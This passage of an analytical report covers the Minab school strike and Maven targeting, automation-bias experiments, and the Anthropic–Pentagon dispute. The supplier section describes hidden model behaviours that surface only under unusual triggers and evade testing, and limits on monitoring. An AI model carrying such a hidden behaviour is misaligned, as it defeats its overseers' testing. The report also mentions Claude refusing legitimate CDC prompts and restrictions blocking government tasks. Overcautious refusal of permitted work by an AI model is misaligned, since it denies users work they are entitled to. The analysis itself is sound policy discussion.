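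Time pressure is also a well-supported explanation for the error, since CNN's sources blamed the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. But the United States and Israel created much of that pressure themselves, because they chose when to begin and American planners had been preparing targets in Iran for decades.

Overreliance on AI is the least clear of these causes. It could mean that analysts assumed Maven had checked how old the data was, or that Maven produced so many targets that nobody had time to check them. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance before the war. But a former senior defence official told the newspaper he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list. If it was, the military did not need software to find it. Maven's logs should show whether it ranked the school, who saw the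 warnings and how long anyone spent on the file.

Faster software can contribute to such a strike without making an error itself. Suppose 1 per cent of the records in a target database are out of date, and analysts have time to recheck 200 targets before the war begins. They would expect to find both wrong targets on a list of 200, but on a list of 1,000 they would on average find two of the ten and leave eight on the list. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With a shorter list, planners might have left out the base in Minab, though its position near the strait may have made it a priority anyway.

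Slow work also creates unplanned chances to notice a mistake. When officers copy coordinates between systems, look for pictures and call a colleague about a target, several people see the site, and one of them may ask about the playground. On a single platform, an entry can pass from the database to a strike plan after far fewer people have seen it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that speed and scale are changing human judgment in targeting, partly because operators face many more decisions. The software can also make an old label look more reliable than it is, and Just Security warns that Maven may have given the outdated classification a "false aura of analytical confidence".

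More time alone might not have saved the school, though. The correction had been in another system for almost seven years, and no one had found it through the slower peacetime process either. Someone had to look for it, and the rush at the start of the war made that less likely.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

Before the war, the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who helped prevent such mistakes. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on a civilian protection programme the Pentagon adopted in 2022, and former staff say about 90 per cent of it is gone. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, 2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the programme's main centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that the military refilled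 a handful of its posts for the Iran campaign.

Before a war, these teams would have mapped where civilians lived and worked, and updated the no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work on the list, which people at the Pentagon already knew was out of date. It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was on it. Bryant lost his job in the cuts and is now a prominent critic of Hegseth. But the centre's staffing figures come from the Pentagon's own report, and in May the department's inspector general described its civilian protection efforts as largely "inactive".

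The cuts removed a chance to catch the error, but the wrong label predated them and went uncorrected while the centre was fully staffed, so a larger team might also have missed this one entry among thousands. Some critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders too slow to adapt.

The cuts are also poor evidence that war or foreign competition weakens a state's checks. The Pentagon made them before the war with Iran, and ProPublica links them to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality", not to anything a rival had done. The bypassed warnings are better evidence that war weakens checks, because CNN's sources said they were bypassed due to the rush to begin the campaign.

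With fewer staff, the military is also less able to notice its mistakes afterwards. It abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm in 2025. In May 2026, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions, Cooper said he knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran that reportedly harmed civilians.

AI may make up for some of the lost staff. The same Pentagon report describes an assistant that cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. A current defence official also said that a civilian-mapping tool built on Maven provided a "better layer of protection". This is a real argument for AI, since nine people cannot map a country by hand. But the 97 per cent figure measures speed, not how many schools the assistant missed.

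### Precautions, negligence and war crimes

The law of war judges a building by its use at the time of the attack, so the school's past use as a naval facility did not make it a lawful target. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the strike with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the school was a fixed building whose civilian use was visible in public satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise concludes that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The legal duty to verify a target applies even if American doctrine may treat vetting as optional.

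A breach of that duty is not automatically a war crime. Just Security, which assessed the case when only the preliminary findings were known, argued that a targeting error caused by old data would fall well short of the intent required under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which the United States has not joined. It also considered commanders unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. It thought dereliction of duty under American military law was a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would only have to show that someone negligently failed to perform a duty they knew or should have known about.

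In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, Crust News reports. That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission described the school as "clearly identifiable" and judged the failure to update the database to be worse than simple negligence. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

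The reports of bypassed warnings make the mission's view easier to defend. A commander who knows that the data is old and attacks anyway accepts a risk of hitting civilians, which is worse than overlooking it. Still, a commander could not learn from a general warning about old records that this building was full of children. The unpublished inquiry could show what the warnings contained and who chose to bypass them.

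### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before they are approved.

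These changes would probably have helped at Minab. The school appeared on public maps and in an Iranian business listing, and its play area was visible in satellite images. A program that compared the target list with such sources could have found the discrepancy in seconds and sent the target to an analyst. Several targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that such automated comparisons could reduce errors.

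The new tool provides an independent check only if it draws on separate sources. A public map is separate from a military database, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error. But a language model that rereads old intelligence reports may find the same wrong label in all of them and count the repetition as confirmation. The tool will also miss civilian uses that leave no public trace, such as a clinic that opened last month or a house that relatives have just moved into. Analysts may then check less carefully because the software found nothing wrong.

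Someone must also have the time and authority to act on a warning. If the tool flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took an hour to check, ten analysts would need ten hours. Commanders who have already bypassed warnings to save time could do so again. A rule that suspends a flagged target until a named officer resolves the problem would make warnings harder to bypass, but The Yeshiva World's summary mentions no such rule.

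Maven still cannot correct the official target database by itself. If an analyst confirms that a building is now a school, someone has to update the official entry, or the wrong label can return in the next war plan. That step failed after the analyst's note in 2019. Connecting the databases and making one office clearly responsible for each entry may protect more people than adding more AI. The military could test the new tool by running it on every target struck in Iran and publishing the number of errors it finds.

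## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's targeting advice

Central Command's changes to Maven after the Minab strike will protect people only if analysts act on the software's warnings and catch the mistakes it doesn't flag. They could fail through automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output too readily, or through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment even when they have good reason to think the machine is more reliable.

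*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to, errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a wrongly labelled building because the software recommended it, and an error of omission by never looking at the building because no warning appeared. Even unsophisticated software can lead to such errors. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, because those who relied on it found mass theft easier to believe than a software fault.

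Automation bias and algorithm aversion both threaten control over targeting systems. Automation bias makes people less likely to notice a system's errors, while aversion can lead a commander to dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school. A remedy for one can worsen the other, since analysts who have learned to distrust the software may also ignore its good advice.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

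During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the software that tracked aircraft and distinguished friendly planes from enemy missiles. The Army also used the automated settings by default, so the crews' reliance on the machine reflected Army practice as well as individual psychology.

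The US Navy took a different approach with AEGIS, the air-defence system on its warships. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the Army's procedures favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured the operator. But the Navy's approach could also fail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. AEGIS had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

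These cases show that operators in combat can err in both directions and that their organisation's rules influence which error they tend to make. The cases can't be used to estimate how common either error is, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew used the system correctly. Experiments can measure the error rates more directly.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn ran an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

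People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how much participants trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

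The experiment did not assign people different amounts of knowledge, so something else about the better-informed participants could explain part of the pattern. The curve is also least certain for experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

### The West Point study

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used the same task to test future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the experiment in return for a few bonus points. The comparison group was 702 people from the 2022 nine-country data who were aged 25 or under and had attended university, not a sample of the American public as a whole.

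Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hard or impossible to see. The first five rounds were easier than the rest.

After giving a first answer, a participant usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. In some rounds, the participant received no advice, as a control.

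The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Comparison group | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
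| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. With margins of error, they range from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the comparison group and from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets were less than half as likely as the comparison group to make a mistake because of the AI's advice.

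The figures for aversion are harder to interpret. The comparison group completed 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers almost exactly that many, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a participant whose first answer was correct, who received correct advice and kept the same answer, would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The study is therefore poor evidence that people ignore good advice nearly half the time.

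### What military training may have changed

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions probably explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher than the comparison group, 0.41 against 0.25, on an index from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it. They were also more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people. Cadets who disagreed with that claim outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while in the comparison group those who agreed led by 27 points.

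However, neither a participant's score on that index nor their trust in AI predicted whether they would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for West Point attendance. Something other than knowledge of AI may have protected the cadets. West Point selects its students and gives them military training unrelated to software. ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys, so by 2025 the cadets had probably seen chatbots give wrong answers in a confident tone. A better test would give the AI training to a random half of a class and compare the two halves.

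The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group's rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so knowing the description did not help participants judge it. A company that exaggerated its testing could therefore mislead officers who take such information seriously.

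### Time pressure, experience and very accurate software

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier studies mostly asked soldiers for their opinions. Paul Lushenko, who has surveyed American military samples, told Small Wars Journal that the military and the public both believe "there ought to be human oversight". But people who want oversight may still be bad at providing it.

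The best recent evidence on time pressure comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which describes an experiment in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. AI advice improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make participants follow wrong advice more often, although the researchers say this may be due to how they simulated the pressure. It did seem to make the consequences of following wrong advice worse, since performance fell further than time pressure alone would explain. If the same holds in targeting, analysts in a fast campaign could make more serious errors without accepting a larger share of wrong recommendations.

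Experience does not reliably keep people from relying too much on a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study of mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, but also a 1998 study that found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

People can get worse at correcting software as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program gets 34 of 342 targets wrong and analysts catch 80 per cent of its errors, so about seven wrong targets get through. A better program gets only three wrong, but the analysts have stopped checking and catch none. The better program is still safer, but if the enemy finds a way to fool it, nobody is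 likely to notice.

### How far the results apply to war

Two differences suggest that automation bias is stronger in war than in the aircraft experiments. Participants in the experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice. In Maven, the yellow box is already on the image when the analyst looks at it, and someone who has not yet formed an opinion is probably easier to sway. The software in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, and an analyst whose program has been right about the last 200 targets has much less reason to check the next one.

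Other differences could have the opposite effect. An analyst may have minutes or hours to decide, and can ask a colleague or look for other evidence. The stakes are also much higher, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. That caution could reduce automation bias, but it could also increase aversion to the algorithm.

Military hierarchy is another cause of error, which the experiments did not test. Nobody ordered the cadets to trust the AI or praised them for answering quickly. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, senior commanders are at fault, not the operator's psychology. They apply this reasoning to Gaza. They think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds are probably wrong, and they attribute the use of Lavender to the level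 of confidence that commanders accepted.

The task was also simpler than targeting. In the easier rounds, participants could get the right answer from the aircraft's shape, but no picture can show whether a man loading a truck is a fighter. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a background paper for UN talks, lists choosing a target, choosing how much force to use and weighing the expected harm to civilians among the decisions that militaries now make with AI. The aircraft experiments apply only to the part of choosing a target that involves recognising an object.

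The comparison between cadets and other young people is probably more reliable than the percentages. The 8.3 per cent estimate does not predict how often officers will approve a wrong target. The cadets were also about 22 years old, and Kahn and colleagues say sergeants and mid-career officers could be more or less prone to these errors.

### How many analysts a careful review would take

Even well-trained analysts need time to review targets. If a proper review of one target takes two analyst-hours, reviewing the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day would take 684 hours, the work of about 86 people on eight-hour shifts. A day with 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or 250 people's shifts. The two-hour figure is an assumption, because the Pentagon has not published how long its reviews take, but it falls within the range of three minutes to five hours that The Washington Post reported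 for Israeli vetting.

If the number of analysts stays the same while the number of targets grows, the time for each target shrinks:

| Analysts on eight-hour shifts | Time per target at 342 a day | Time per target at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| 86 | 2 hours | 41 minutes |
| 250 | 5 hours 51 minutes | 2 hours |

The first row uses the size of the targeting cell from the Army's Maven exercises and assumes its members only review targets. The true workload would be higher, because these figures count only targets that were struck. If analysts rejected one proposal in four, they would have to review 456 to approve 342, which would take 912 hours, or 114 people.

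Eighty-six reviewers is a small number for the American military, fewer than one in a thousand of Maven's more than 100,000 users. Analysts who know the region and its languages are scarcer, but staffing alone does not seem to rule out a two-hour review. Before a war begins, the same 86 people could also review 1,000 fixed targets in about three days, though they would have to recheck any whose use might since have changed. They would not have that time for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a moving missile launcher.

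### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission is a human rights body of the House of Representatives, not one of the committees that oversee the armed forces. The testimony is therefore better evidence of informed outsiders' concerns than of what happens in an American targeting cell.

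Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, according to CNN. This is compatible with what the witnesses said, because an officer with ten minutes and a misleading summary still makes the decision. CNN also reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

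### Training and displayed uncertainty

Training has the most experimental support of any remedy, though that support is indirect. Judging by the nine-country results, a short course could even do harm by moving people from wariness to overconfidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards that would require users to show they understand a system's limits. The Pentagon is far from meeting such a standard with its commercial language models, because only a small fraction of users had received any training by May 2026.

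Software could also display how uncertain its advice is. The cadets' response to the adviser's description suggests that some users would take this into account. But the display helps only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate, and the US Air Force's experimental targeting program assigned high confidence to its results even though they were usually wrong.

People can also ignore warnings. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and disregarded several alerts before the crash. Tesla made its alerts more prominent in a 2023 recall of two million cars, and the following April the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into the software and the update. Commanders also reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike.

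*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of research by Romeo and Conti (2025), found, according to Kahn and colleagues' summary, that the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Maven could, for example, hide its label until the analyst had recorded a first judgment, as the aircraft experiments did. That would be impractical for thousands of detections an hour but feasible for the few hundred that become targets. The military could also insert known false targets into the queue and count how many the analysts catch, to measure automation bias under real working conditions.

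### A second reviewer and a slower tempo

A second reviewer adds little unless they start from separate evidence, which doubles the work. At 342 targets a day and two hours per review, reviewing each target twice independently would require 1,368 hours of work a day, or 171 people working eight hours each.

A bipartisan bill in Congress would similarly require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after the bill became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in a letter to the armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from choosing and killing a person without real human control.

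The bill's main difficulty is deciding what counts as a non-AI source. A satellite photograph is one in principle, but software may have chosen which photograph the analyst sees. A human informant's report may reach the analyst only as a language model's summary. The old database entry for Minab was also a non-AI source, and it would have confirmed the wrong target. A rule that required recent and separate evidence would protect civilians better than one that only excluded AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also think Congress's efforts leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

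A cap on the number of targets reviewed each day would keep the time per target from shrinking. With 86 analysts and two hours for each review, the limit would be 344 targets a day. Commanders would object that an enemy could use the delay to move its missiles and fire them, which could kill many people on the first day of a war. They would also want exemptions for urgent targets, and officers under pressure might then call almost any target urgent. Capping only fixed sites would avoid much of the danger of delay, since a building will usually still be there the next day. Such a cap would have covered the school in Minab, but the extra time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to look at a recent picture.

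## Companies that supply the models: the Anthropic and Microsoft disputes

Commanders and legislators can limit how an army uses targeting software, and so can the companies that supply it. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by ordering the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The next day the United States went to war with Iran, and its forces used Claude to help choose targets.

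An analyst who typed a question into Maven depended on Palantir for the platform, on Anthropic for the model and on a cloud company for the servers. Each company could in principle limit what the military did, but how much it could do so depends on what it can still access after delivery.

### What a supplier can still do on a classified network

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies that the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

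| Source of influence | Ordinary commercial service | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The supplier or its cloud partner runs the model and can cut off access | Anthropic hands over the model and cannot open, alter or shut down that copy |
| Monitoring | Software can detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Software records risk scores, but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
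| Updates | The supplier can change the model at any time | Anthropic must supply a whole new model, which the cloud company and the Pentagon test first |
| Usage terms | A contract, backed by monitoring | A contract only, since Anthropic cannot see what users ask |
| Safety training | Part of the model | Part of the model |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can close the account | Anthropic can refuse to supply the next model, but cannot recall the current one |

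Much of the right-hand column comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, so it is one party's evidence. But the government did not rebut it, and its own account moved closer to Anthropic's. On 17 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the court that Anthropic would be "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the danger of a tampered update. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its true concern.

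Safety training is the only influence that continues inside the network. A model trained to refuse certain requests will do so whether or not its maker is monitoring it, and it will sometimes refuse requests it should answer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. An army would be much less tolerant of a refusal during an air raid.

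A supplier could also hide an unwanted behaviour in a new model. The Pentagon tests each model before use, but tests often miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random prompts will miss the fault about 37 per cent of the time. A behaviour designed to appear only in unusual circumstances would be even harder to catch. This is a reasonable worry about any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

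### From contract to ultimatum

In 2024 the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For the first two years, nobody at the Pentagon recorded these restrictions as a security problem. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

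The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. By January 2026, its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

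American forces had by then captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on 3 January. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that they had used Claude in the raid through Palantir. Claude's role is not public. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Lin's order does not name the operation, though press reports linked the complaint to Venezuela. The record does not establish whether the executive was asking about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

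On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

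President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them. Hegseth issued the supply chain order a little over an hour later. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, a ban the government later admitted had no basis in statute.

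The phase-out is the best evidence of how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. A memorandum of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the company's products, nearly five times the length of the 38-day campaign in Iran. Although the Pentagon could decide quickly to drop Claude, it could not replace it within a campaign of that length.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The courts reached conflicting final rulings.

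| | District court, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law first passed for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
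| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion stands |

The different wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. Judge Lin read the law in her case as aimed at covert acts and hacks, which would not include an openly stated contract term. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

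Katsas held that Anthropic's actions mattered, whatever its reasons for them, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

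The courts also disagree about the Pentagon's motives, and the wording of the laws does not resolve this disagreement. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it contracts. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the clause.

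Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time. Michael finished his four-page risk memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, and listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

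Katsas's chronology shows that criticism alone did not cause the designation. The refusal alone doesn't explain it either, since the same two limits had been in force for two years. The ban on all commercial dealings is especially hard to explain as protection, because buying office furniture from a company doesn't give Anthropic a way into a weapons system. The Pentagon could instead have stopped buying Claude. Anthropic never disputed that it could do this, and had offered to help.

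The case is still open. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, citing the "active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a narrower purpose.

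In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

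### The terms rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Axios reported that month that Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic.

OpenAI said that its agreement kept limits much like Anthropic's, but the contract language it published is looser on weapons. It allows use for all lawful purposes and bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person in the loop, so the clause may forbid very little, and the Pentagon could narrow it further by revising the directive.

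OpenAI did keep some practical influence. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that it controlled and security-cleared employees involved. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater". But they could give OpenAI more power over a running system than Anthropic ever had, because software can block a request immediately, while a contract term works only if someone reports a breach. If so, OpenAI should also worry about the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because a supplier whose filter stops a military task has denied the use of a system, whatever its contract says.

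This is the same kind of race as in the two-state game, but between companies. Each supplier knows that if it insists on a limit, it will lose the contract to one that does not. The evidence for this race is better than for the one between states, because the Pentagon openly used the existence of willing competitors to pressure Anthropic.

### The argument for the Pentagon

Americans can vote out a president who misuses force, and Congress can change the law or withhold funding, but neither voters nor Congress can remove the head of Anthropic. If a supplier's terms forbid what the law permits, a private company has in effect added a rule of war for one country's army, and it could change that rule after a sale, a boardroom dispute or a change of mind. A company with different politics could use the same power to demand that its customers support an ally it favors or refuse to help defend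 one it dislikes.

The practical objection is delay. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the two limits. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Both accounts can describe the same conversation, because a company may think it is being flexible while an officer worries about having to call it for permission as 200 drones approach a base.

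Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses. This is the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's case, because it does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. A commander needs to know before a battle what the software will do, and a vague limit is a problem even when everyone means well. Even the Pentagon's own directive, for instance, is unclear about what counts as "autonomous".

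### The argument for the maker

Anthropic's case on weapons is about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably. He said the proposed limits came from knowledge of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A maker sees failures across many customers and tests that a single buyer may miss. The US Air Force's overconfident targeting program, for example, would have looked excellent to a buyer who saw only its confidence scores.

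A company that knows its product is unsafe for a purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. Software can be unreliable even when its use is lawful and a general has the authority to order the attack. Refusing also does not take away anything the state already had. The Pentagon could still build its own model or buy another, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

This argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. But the company also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about what the law should be, and engineers have no special authority to make it. The argument about weapons will also weaken with time. If a later Claude performs better than soldiers in fair tests,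 Anthropic will have to drop the limit or defend it on moral grounds.

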